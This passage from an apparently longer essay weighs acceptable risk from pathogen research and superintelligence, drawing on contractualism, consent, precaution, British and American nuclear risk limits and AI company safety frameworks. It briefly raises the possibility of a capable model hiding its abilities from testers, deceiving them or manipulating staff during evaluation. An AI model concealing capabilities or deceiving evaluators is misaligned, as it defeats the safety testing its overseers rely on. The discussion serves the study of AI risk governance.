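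A system of exchanges can benefit everyone and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore adds a demand for justice, that a person's exposure to risk must be part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage" (quoted in van de Poel, 2025, *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*). Anyone who wants to put a particular person at risk must then justify exposing her, not just show that the risk is worth taking in general.

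Dangerous pathogen research could pass or fail this test, depending on what we count as the system. Medical research as a whole benefits almost everyone, and a person protected by vaccines may have to accept some risk from the laboratories that develop them. The ferret experiments alone offer her much less. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) quotes a further condition from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. Under this condition, a laboratory cannot defend an experiment by pointing to the achievements of safer ones. Laurie Garrett observes that poor people have never received vaccines in time during an epidemic. This also counts against the research, because they share the risk of an escape but not the protection.

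The race to superintelligence is less fair than driving. Drivers endanger one another about equally, but an AI company imposes a far greater risk on a farmer in Malawi than she imposes on it. For her to benefit from a launch that carries a 10% risk of extinction, her remaining life would have to become at least 11% more valuable if the launch succeeds. If she has 40 years left, an extra four and a half healthy years would be enough. A successful superintelligence might well provide those years, but she has no guarantee of receiving them. Companies would come closer to meeting Hansson's test if they bound themselves in advance to share the gains with people who are not their customers.

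The 2013 version of his principle adds that the exposed person must have as much influence over the risk as everyone in her position can have without losing the benefits. At present she has almost no influence over it. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) finds this version hard to apply because it calls for a practice that seeks justice without saying what justice requires. If we want to use the principle to judge whether a risk is unjust, we cannot start by assuming the answer. Even so, applying it means considering facts that a risk-benefit total omits, such as who would receive the gains and whether those exposed have any say.

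### Contractualism before and after the outcome

Contractualism gives a more exact account of when someone can object. In the version developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person objects on their own behalf. People cannot add their objections together, so the strongest individual objection usually wins.

Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* illustrates this with Scanlon's case of Jones, a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. The combined annoyance of millions of viewers might outweigh his pain, but no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his, so the rescuer should stop the broadcast.

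If an outcome is uncertain, contractualists disagree about when to compare people's objections. Morgan-Knapp imagines a factory whose pollution gives each of a million people a 1-in-500,000 chance of fatal cancer, so about two will die. An ex ante contractualist compares people's prospects before anyone knows who will fall ill, and concludes that nobody can reasonably object if each person stands to gain more from the factory than they lose from the tiny risk. An ex post contractualist considers the people who will get cancer. We do not know who they will be, but we can be fairly sure there will be some, and they lose far more than anyone else would if the factory closed.

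The factory passes the ex ante calculation because everyone expects to gain, and a standard risk-benefit analysis would approve it too. Morgan-Knapp points out that the two methods give different results when some people can expect to lose. He thinks he would be one of them if companies drilled for shale gas near his home, since he would bear the risks without selling any drilling rights. A large gain to the companies and their customers could produce a favourable total, but he could still object. However, if every such person could veto each project, there would be no energy industry, and he would be worse off than with the drilling. He therefore considers judging whole systems of regulation, as Hansson does, rather than individual projects.

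Johann Frick, the best-known defender of the ex ante view, supported it in 2015 with the example of mass vaccination. Suppose a disease will leave each of a million children with a permanent limp, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one child in 100,000. Parents who care only about their own child have good reason to accept the vaccine, although about ten children will die. On the ex post view, those ten deaths outweigh any child's limp, so health officials would have to withhold the vaccine.

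The main difficulty for the ex ante view arises when someone knows who the victims will be. If a cheap blood test identified the ten children in advance, each of them would have a decisive objection to a programme that forced them to take part. Officials could remove that objection by choosing not to run the test, though the same ten children would die. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) criticises Frick's view for giving identified lives priority over unidentified ones. The ex ante view also gives an uncomfortable answer in the gas leak case. The repairman's 90% risk gives him a far stronger objection than any neighbour's 0.1%, so the manager must release the gas, even though ten people are expected to die as a result.

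The ex post view has the opposite problem, since it seems to forbid almost any activity that will eventually kill someone. Endörfer limits it to foreseeable harm, meaning that the chance of at least one victim is close to 100%. That allows one person to make toast, but aeroplanes, roads and building sites all foreseeably kill people. He adds that when death is at stake on both sides, the number of people on each side can break the tie, so ambulances may speed if this kills one person but saves two who would otherwise die. Where the benefit is only convenience, he accepts the strict result and suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over people's homes unless those below can be compensated. This is consistent, but it would forbid much that most people, including most of those at risk, are content to allow.

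### Whether money can answer the objection

Compensation makes the ex post view less strict. Endörfer uses the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people in his position each have a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris. Jeb is hit and loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss. An airline could pay that sum to each of the ten or so people it injures, or it could pay all ten million people 50 cents in advance and give the injured nothing more. Either scheme is expected to cost $5 million.

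An ex ante contractualist who looks only at expected payments has no reason to prefer one scheme to the other. On this view, if the airline raised the advance payment to a dollar, Jeb should prefer that to being insured. Endörfer finds it callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that he has already been paid his dollar. One reply is that everyone has a duty to help an injured person regardless of any advance payment. But if that duty covers only first aid, Jeb is still much worse off than he needed to be, and if it covers the full $500,000, the ex post view would allow flying too.

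Another reply is that people dislike risk. It is stronger than Endörfer allows, because half a million dollars means much more to a farmer who can no longer work than a dollar means to him while he is healthy, so most people would want the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, such as $10,000, would still persuade them to give it up. That may be true, but paying $10,000 to ten million people costs $100 billion, so no airline would choose it over insurance. He replies that each contributor's share might be small, but people who have to share a bill 20,000 times higher can fairly object too.

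Some conduct, such as shooting at strangers' legs, is wrong even if the victims are fully compensated. Money cannot make up for some harms, above all death, although it can support a victim's family. A duty to compensate would still discourage the most dangerous work. Gryphon's lowest estimate of the chance that US research causes an accidental pandemic is 0.002% a year, and the lowest death toll that Lipsitch and Inglesby's inputs imply is 17 million. Multiplying the two gives 340 expected deaths a year. At the $10 million that US agencies place on a life, fair insurance would cost $3.4 billion a year, which the few laboratories that do such experiments could hardly pay. If their work is worth more than that to the public, governments could pay the premium, but they would then have to defend the expense openly.

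### When the possible harm is extinction

After extinction, nobody is left to pay or be paid, so a company could only compensate people in advance. At $10 million a life, compensation for a 10% risk of extinction would be $1 million per person, or $8.2 quadrillion for everyone alive. Even at $100,000 a life, the total would be $82 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year. No company could pay this in cash, so any compensation would have to come from the technology's own benefits, which people receive only if the gamble succeeds.

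Ex post contractualism is usually the stricter view, but it is oddly lenient about extinction risks. Suppose two technologies each expose 8.2 billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. The first kills people independently of one another, as traffic does, so about 8,200 will die, and ex post contractualists would forbid it unless it prevents comparable harm. The second kills either everyone or no one. Because it will almost certainly kill no one, the deaths are not foreseeable by Endörfer's definition, and contractualists may discount them. Even a 10% risk would fall far short of Endörfer's threshold. Yet few people would want to be stricter about 8,200 scattered deaths than about the same expected number from human extinction.

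The theory is stricter if applied to the whole practice of releasing ever more powerful models. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 87% after a hundred releases, and the deaths would be close to foreseeable. But supporters of AI also expect it to save lives, so people would die either way, and an ex post contractualist would be back to breaking the tie by comparing how many would die with and without the technology.

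A different problem with the ex ante view is that it gives very little weight to future generations. Rethink Priorities applies the view to a donor who can either pay for malaria nets or very slightly lower the chance of extinction, for instance from an asteroid. On this view, a child who would otherwise catch malaria has a much stronger claim to help than anyone has to a minute reduction in risk. People in the distant future, who dominate the comparison on an impersonal view, have almost no claim because each of them has only a tiny chance of ever existing.

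This argument does not excuse a company that creates a large risk. A 10% chance of extinction takes an expected four years of life from someone with 40 years left, which gives that person a serious objection. The company would also be causing the danger, whereas the donor only fails to reduce one.

Although everyone faces the same probability of extinction, they do not all have the same reason to object. Suppose a technology adds 20 years to every life if it succeeds and kills everyone at once if it fails, and that the only alternative is never to launch it. Someone with *r* years left can expect (1 − P) × (*r* + 20) years after a launch, where P is the risk of failure. By the same comparison of life expectancies that Bostrom uses, they gain if

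P < 20/(*r* + 20)

| Years left without the technology | Highest risk at which the person gains | Change in expected years at a 30% risk | Change in expected years at a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | +11 | +8 |
| 40 | 33% | +2 | −4 |
| 70 | 22% | −7 | −16 |

Everyone in the table gains from a launch if the risk is below 22%, and everyone loses if it is above 67%. Between those figures, the oldest person wants the launch and the youngest does not. If we measure objections in expected years, an ex ante contractualist allows the launch below a 33% risk and rejects it above that. At 30%, the oldest person would lose 11 years from a ban, while the youngest would lose only seven from a launch. At 40%, the youngest would lose 16 years from a launch, while the oldest would lose eight from a ban.

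The number of people on each side makes no difference to this result. If there were ten young people for every old one, a launch at 30% would reduce total expected years of life, but an ex ante contractualist would still allow it. Refusing to add up objections protects a minority from the majority, and here the minority is the old people who want to gamble. If we compare full losses instead of expected ones, the young person has the stronger objection, because a failed launch takes away 70 years and a ban denies the old person only 20.

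The conflict arises because nobody can opt out. If the technology were a pill with the same odds, the old could take it and the young could refuse. Cutting the risk from 30% to 20% before launch would also help, because even the youngest person in the table would then have a reason to accept, though some of the oldest would die during the delay.

### Individual and collective consent

A person can refuse a risk that would benefit them, or agree to one that would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that in medicine, informed consent gives a single patient with no expertise a veto over what doctors do to them. It might seem that AI companies and laboratories should likewise need consent from each person they expose to risk.

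Getting consent from everyone exposed to a technology is very difficult because so many people are affected. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, observes that a medical decision typically involves only one patient. If everyone affected by a technology had a veto, one person could stop all driving in their town, and another could stop their neighbours from heating their homes with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates." Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, therefore rejects attempts to apply informed consent to engineering, business and land-use planning, where decision-makers deal with people as groups. Häggström accepts the dilemma that a veto would stop nearly every large project, while having no veto would expose some people to a risk they had not agreed to.

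A veto also favours whatever happens by default when people disagree. Häggström cites Wong's 2016 discussion of consent to geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) and considers it perhaps the closest parallel to advanced AI. If one country cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight, no other country could opt out. Farmers who feared a loss of rain would want to veto the project, while islanders threatened by rising seas might want to veto a decision to do nothing. Both groups have a serious objection, so a rule that gives a veto only to the farmers favours them over the islanders. The old and the young in the example above are in the same position.

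Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts this helps, because people differ in how much risk they are willing to take. A cautious person and a gambler could have the same information and equal concern for others and still disagree about a 5% risk of extinction. To predict what everyone would accept, we would first have to choose one attitude to risk for all of them.

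Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard for AI, but that companies still need what he calls "democratically legitimate collective consent." He argues that even if the companies avoid a catastrophe, they will probably disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. He thinks real consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition being met.

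One objection is that societies adopted electricity and the car without a vote, and would be poorer if they had waited for one. But people could regulate those technologies after seeing the harm they did. They could not do that after extinction, so the case for asking first is much stronger. Häggström's standard for an informed electorate may be too high, since voters rarely understand any complex policy well. A more reasonable standard would be that they know the main facts, including what the developers believe about the danger.

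Deciding who should vote is harder. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population and cannot consent on behalf of Indonesians by holding an election. A worldwide vote would avoid this problem, but a majority could still impose a bad gamble on everyone else. In the earlier example, a launch at a 30% risk raises life expectancy for anyone with fewer than about 47 years left. That includes most adults, so the launch would win if people voted to maximize their own life expectancy, even though it would lower life expectancy for nearly every child. Neither children nor later generations would have a vote.

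Many parents would vote for their children's interests, but a fair procedure should not depend on that. Majority approval gives a government some authority to act that a company lacks, but it does not remove the objection of those who were outvoted. They are still entitled to ask for a lower risk or a larger share of the benefits before the launch goes ahead.

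## Precaution and numerical limits on acceptable risk

People who ask for a lower risk have to say how low it should be, and an expected-value comparison requires a probability. Both numbers are hard to determine for a technology with no track record. The precautionary principle is a guide to acting when nobody knows the probability of a disaster. A tolerability limit is a probability of harm above which a regulator will not allow an activity, whatever its benefits.

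### Weak and strong precaution

Under weak versions of the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is not an excuse for doing nothing. The best known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A government can accept this and still decide that a particular measure costs too much.

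Strong versions of the precautionary principle demand action and shift the burden of proof. In 1998, scientists and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, declared that people should take precautions against a threatened harm even before cause and effect are fully established, and that whoever proposes an activity should have to prove it is safe. Häggström asks the same of AI developers. The main reason for such demands is the size of the stakes. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

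The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both acting and refraining. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe protects some patients from side effects, but others may die of the disease in the meantime. Nuclear power is a larger example. In his 2023 essay *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson argues that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, sure that they were being careful, drove up its cost and so made the world burn more fossil fuel. A strict precautionary principle would have forbidden both the reactors and the coal plants.

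Sunstein suspects that people overlook this because they see the dangers on only one side. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics is the precautionary principle helpful*, he thinks many supporters of precaution wrongly assume that natural things are safer than new ones, although tobacco is both natural and deadly. People also hate losses more than they enjoy gains, so they notice what a technology might destroy and overlook the benefits they give up without it.

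These biases may explain why people support a precaution, but they do not show that it is mistaken. Nobody faces a comparable danger if scientists refrain from building mirror bacteria, so even the strong principle gives a clear answer in that case. Sunstein's objection is more serious for AI, because AI might have saved some of the people who die during a delay.

### When to avoid the worst outcome

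One way to make precaution more exact is to compare only the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. Anyone who always followed it would never cross a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), borrowed three conditions from John Rawls under which the rule is reasonable:

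- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about any gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that a merely imaginable disaster does not count.

Mirror bacteria meet all three conditions. The ferret experiments more or less meet them too, since estimates of their risk differ by a factor of millions and safer methods supply most of their benefit. For superintelligence, people mainly disagree about how much they care about the possible gain. Someone content with an ordinary lifespan and the benefits of specialised AI may care little about it, while someone with an incurable disease may care about it more than anything else. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery assumes that we are all in the second position. Gardiner's conditions cannot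 settle that dispute, but they do show that someone could reject precaution for reasons other than a low estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

When probabilities are unknown, treating every possibility as equally likely does not give a reliable estimate if the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways in which humanity could survive AI: technical obstacles stop it from becoming powerful enough, people ban it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people can reliably detect and disable a dangerous system. If each has an even chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is one in sixteen, or about 6%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replies that someone with no information should give a higher figure because of how the four are related.

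Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) replies to Sunstein. Steel points out that any usable version of the principle has to specify a level of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. He also requires the remedy to be proportionate, which means that the version recommending it must not also forbid it, and that it should be the least costly of the remedies that pass this test.

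A precautionary rule has to require more than a conceivable catastrophe. If any conceivable catastrophe justified a pause in AI development, the same rule would also forbid the pause, because pausing could conceivably drive the work into secret laboratories and make a catastrophe more likely. If the rule instead requires a plausible mechanism and some supporting evidence, perhaps only one of the two dangers will qualify. We can't know which until we look, but we have to hold both to the same standard. Steel also prefers less burdensome remedies, so if screening synthetic DNA orders would reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic as much as banning AI models trained on biology, the screening should come first.

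Even a version of the precautionary principle that passes Steel's tests can give opposite answers about the same technology. In 2025 the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, pointed out that the answer depends on how many decisions we judge together. One new AI model adds little risk and brings real benefits, so precaution may permit or even require its release, but the whole series of models may carry enough risk to justify stopping. The threshold for precaution is also vague, so no single release clearly crosses it. Vredenburgh sees no neutral way to choose between judging each release and judging the series and, given the record on climate change, expects politicians to prefer the short-term view. But a company already raising money and building data centres for its next several models has largely decided on the series, so it should have to defend the whole series.

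### Learning by trial and error

The most developed case against precaution is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. He argued that people discover most dangers, and most ways to prevent them, by using things, so a rule that forbids trials without a guarantee against error removes the main source of knowledge about safety. An activity can also be both dangerous and protective. Jogging raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over a lifetime, so someone who avoids jogging because of the immediate danger ends up less safe.

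Wildavsky also argued that a society can spend its money and effort on anticipating and preventing each danger, or on building resilience through general resources such as wealth, knowledge and skilled people, which help it recover from whatever happens. He favoured anticipation for dangers that people understand well and resilience for the rest, because most predicted disasters never occur and many real ones surprise everybody. Rich countries lose fewer people to earthquakes than poor ones do, so a precaution that slows growth may lead to deaths that nobody connects with it.

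In 2004, the philosopher Max More turned similar ideas into the proactionary principle, a rival to the precautionary principle. It places a high value on the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. Under this principle, decision-makers should rely on science rather than collective emotion, count the opportunities lost to a restriction as fully as the harms it would prevent, and keep any restriction proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

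Aaronson made much the same case for language models in February 2023. About a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and as far as he knew it had killed nobody. He suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until the harm reached 0.001% of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He also worried that if researchers called every rude chatbot a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening before a real danger appeared.

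Trial and error has made many technologies safer. Airlines became very safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers corrected the fault in the rest of the fleet. This worked because each crash killed a few hundred people at most, its cause could usually be found, and there was time to fix the other aircraft. dw2blog's *The rise of AI beware binary thinking* (2023) accepts More's argument when the harm is local and people can recover and grow wiser, but not when the ruin would be global. Survivors of a pandemic caused by an escaped virus could learn from it, though perhaps millions of people would have died, whereas extinction would leave nobody to learn.

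A defender of trial and error can reply that developers can start with weaker AI models, which fail in smaller ways. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 did teach the agents' makers something. This reply is good if small failures reliably come before large ones, but Vredenburgh describes how they may not. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks spent decades running down their cash reserves. A bank in trouble could borrow from another, so the early failures were too mild to bring stricter rules, and the system seemed sound until it reached a tipping point. Widespread use of AI across the economy, government and the military could weaken society in the same way.

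Some people expect a serious AI accident to eventually frighten governments into acting. The accident would have to be bad enough to bring about a ban, but not so bad that it was itself the catastrophe. Vredenburgh also sees a moral objection to any regulator who leaves safety rules loose in the hope of such an accident, because the regulator would be using the accident's victims as a means to protect everyone else.

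So More is right that restrictions can do harm, but the burden of proof should not always fall on the same side. It should depend partly on which mistake people could correct. People could lift a mistaken pause but not reverse an extinction, although lifting the pause would not bring back anyone who died during it.

### Inferring acceptable risk from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a method for setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk. He assumed that trial and error had already led society to a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. He hoped to measure that balance and use it to estimate what people would accept from a new technology.

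Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as skiing, smoking, flying and driving, and compared them with the economic value of each activity. He found that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so activities with twice the benefit carried about eight times the risk.

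In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's assumption, which implied that people should regard existing risks as about right. They asked 76 residents of Eugene, Oregon, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The residents wanted many of the risks to be lower, and they saw little connection between an activity's risk and its benefit. They did think that more beneficial activities should be allowed higher risks, and they wanted stricter standards for risks that were involuntary, unfamiliar or poorly understood. Starr's pattern therefore matched the risks they wanted more closely than the risks they thought existed.

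The sample was small, and participants could ask for more safety without giving anything up. But the study exposed the weak point of Starr's method, which is that people may live with a risk because they do not know about it or cannot avoid it. People also tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones, according to James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* (New York Times, September 2026), Broad and Metz quote him on the example of flying, which people think is more dangerous than driving although it is safer. Some alarm about AI probably has the same cause. But AI's popularity does not prove that the public accepts the risk, because people who stopped using a chatbot would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by its maker's next model.

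### The British and American limits

Britain's main workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), states its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It developed the limits for individuals in a study of nuclear power stations, first published in 1988 after a public inquiry recommended it. The United States set safety goals for its reactors in 1986. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, gives the history of those goals in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025).

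| What the number covers | Level | How the regulator uses it |
|---|---|---|
| UK: yearly risk of death for a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this, with rare exceptions |
| UK: yearly risk of death for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this |
| UK: yearly risk of death for anyone | 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable below this |
| UK: an accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | Intolerable above this |
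| US: risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | A goal |
| US: risk of fatal cancer from a reactor for people living nearby | 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes | A goal |
| US: a large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million a year for each reactor | A guideline |

HSE considers both total costs and benefits and the objections of individuals. Above the limit, benefits to other people do not override each person's claim to protection. Below it, costs and benefits count, but unequally, because an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. British courts have never defined "grossly". For high risks, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, starts from a factor of ten (*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making*, 2024). The operator of a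 dangerous plant might therefore have to spend up to £10 million to prevent £1 million of expected harm.

HSE treats risks above its upper limit as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", but allows exceptions, such as for firefighters who take great risks to save lives. It calls its numbers guidelines and says they "rarely bite" because most industries do far better. In the late 1990s, for example, a British resident's yearly risk of death from gas was about one in 1.5 million. Outright bans are rare, but one covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain.

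HSE based its limit for accidents that kill 50 people on the risk that remained at the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, after Parliament had discussed reports on them and the operators had made improvements. Ministers had judged that risk just tolerable. Like Starr, HSE inferred a limit from what society had tolerated. But ministers had examined the Canvey Island risk and could answer to Parliament for accepting it, which cannot be said of most of the risks in Starr's data.

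The American goals are numerically stricter. In the 1980s an American's chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year, and the goal of 0.1% of that is one in two million. Another goal compares a reactor's total risk to society with the risk from other ways to generate electricity. But the NRC decided not to make the numbers a condition for a licence, because the calculations behind them were too uncertain. Instead, it uses them to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough.

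In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee also proposed to give large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as nearly 4,000 deaths. The NRC left this out of its final policy. The proposal matches a common belief that many deaths in one disaster are worse than the same number spread across separate accidents, but someone has to choose the exponent, because it can't be derived from accident records.

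Both countries are now revising their rules to speed up reactor construction. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the British government, rather than its regulators, define what level of risk is tolerable. In a March 2026 statement to Parliament, ministers promised an expert panel on how regulators interpret the limits (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026). Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late by the end of September.

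In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep its limits on radiation doses but drop the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below them. The NRC chairman said this removes ambiguity and does not lower the standard, according to McDermott (2026) in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*. The commission would still require stricter protection as doses approach the limit. But Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the commission concluded the evidence does not support a threshold below which radiation is certainly safe. If every dose may do some harm, a limit alone gives operators no reason to reduce doses below it, even when they could do so at little cost.

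### The limits AI companies set for themselves

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how likely it is to kill someone. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would rate a model from low to critical in each area, and the highest rating would be its overall rating. The company promised not to release a model still rated above medium after safeguards, or further develop one still rated critical.

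The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. Models with "high" capability need safeguards before release, and those with "critical" capability also need them during development. Google DeepMind's framework has similar "critical capability levels", and Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

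A capability threshold determines when a company needs safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once they are in place. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets no maximum probability for such harm, and OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient. Without a fixed limit, the hoped-for benefits can influence that judgement at any level of risk.

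AI developers' safety requirements can also depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, announce the decision, and check that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a clause like OpenAI's, and in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. HSE's limit, by contrast, applies to a chemical company even if a competitor has already exceeded it.

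The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, companies that sign it commit to defining their own tiers of risk, justifying their criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin, and going ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The code covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and it endorses the precautionary principle for risks that the available data cannot fully measure. It sets no number either, so two companies could accept very different levels of risk. But companies that sign have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission can fine those that break the Act's rules.

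AI companies are not unusual in proposing their own measures of safety. Under an American rule of March 2026, applicants who want to build new types of reactor propose the risk measures and targets for their designs (Campbell 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*), but they still need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under the AI companies' frameworks, the company that proposes the threshold also decides whether its model has crossed it.

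The measurements are also a weakness. Häggström points out that no amount of testing can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable model might also hide what it can do, so testers would have to know that it wasn't doing so before they could trust the safety tests. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI lists this kind of concealment among the abilities it still hopes to develop tests for. A sufficiently persuasive model might also manipulate the company's own staff during testing.

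A test can reveal a danger even if it cannot prove safety, and researchers can compare its results with other evidence, so Häggström goes too far in concluding that such tests are, strictly speaking, useless. But his argument is a good reason not to infer a probability from a pass. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly does not apply its numerical framework to sabotage or theft, because an intelligent adversary plans around the defences in a way that accident statistics cannot capture. A terrorist with an AI model would plan around defences in the same way, as would a model that deceives its testers.

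### A 10% risk against the British limit

Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. If the risk is the same each year, that is about 1% a year, some 100 times HSE's limit of 0.01% a year for a member of the public.

HSE puts a person's yearly chance of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, at about one in a hundred. A risk at the public limit increases that chance by about a hundredth of its value, while a 1% risk from AI would double it.

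A yearly risk of 0.01% adds up to about 0.1% over ten years, so a developer who wanted to meet the British standard would have to defend an estimate below one in 1,000 for the decade. Even if Hubinger's figure is ten times too high, the risk would still be ten times the limit. A risk described as "low" can also exceed the limit. Broad and Metz write that scientists rate the risk of a pandemic that kills most people as low, and cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in 30 over a century. That is about one in 3,000 a year, or three times HSE's limit.

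The comparison leaves out several points in the developers' favour. Hubinger's estimate is a judgement, while HSE wrote its limits for plants that engineers can analyse part by part. His estimate also covers the whole industry, whereas HSE generally assesses one site or activity at a time. If five companies shared the risk equally, each would exceed the limit by a factor of about 20. People also accept risks much higher than one in 10,000 for a large benefit to themselves, as surgery patients do. If superintelligence would give each person decades of healthy life, surgery may be a closer comparison than a chemical plant. But patients choose their operations, and HSE's public limit protects people who have not chosen the risk.

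Other omissions have the opposite effect. The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly across years, since Hubinger regarded existing models as fairly safe. If nearly all of it fell in the year a company launched superintelligence, the risk that year would be about 1,000 times the limit. A limit on individual risk is also the same whether people die one at a time or all at once.

HSE's limit on accidents does depend on scale. For accidents that kill 50 people, the limit is one in 5,000 a year, or an expected 0.01 deaths a year. If we keep expected deaths at that level, the limit for an event that kills 8.2 billion people is about one in 820 billion a year. This figure is only an illustration, because HSE intended the rule for large industrial sites and warns that it may not suit other kinds of risk. The figure is also far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any safety argument, so nobody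 could show that a technology met it. Taken literally, it would forbid every project for which someone could describe a plausible route to extinction.

### The Faust parameter

Some people would accept a much higher risk. Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%.

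Many readers took Aaronson's parameter for an estimate of the danger. His second essay, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, separated the two. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, but thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. On balance, he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. Häggström later described the parameter as the level of risk below which Aaronson sees no good reason to halt AI development. That description leaves out the benefit for which the risk is accepted, which matters because someone might accept a 2% risk to save humanity from nuclear war but not to learn what came before the Big Bang.

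A Faust parameter is the risk someone would accept in exchange for a benefit, so it should depend on the benefit. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 2% risk of immediate death is worth taking if success would add about ten months of life. By that standard, Aaronson's 2% is cautious. Spread over ten years, though, it is about 0.2% a year, or 20 times HSE's limit for the public. The two standards disagree because the life expectancy calculation allows a large enough benefit to justify almost any risk, which HSE's limit exists to prevent. It also matters who bears the risk. Faust staked his own soul, but a 2% risk of extinction amounts to 164 million expected deaths among people who may not share Aaronson's curiosity.

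Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He mainly warns that companies might apply such a number to each release separately, although the risks of many releases add up. A limit of 2% makes sense only as a total for all companies and all releases. Somebody would then have to divide it among competitors, each of which would want all of it.

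## Weighing a risk to democracy

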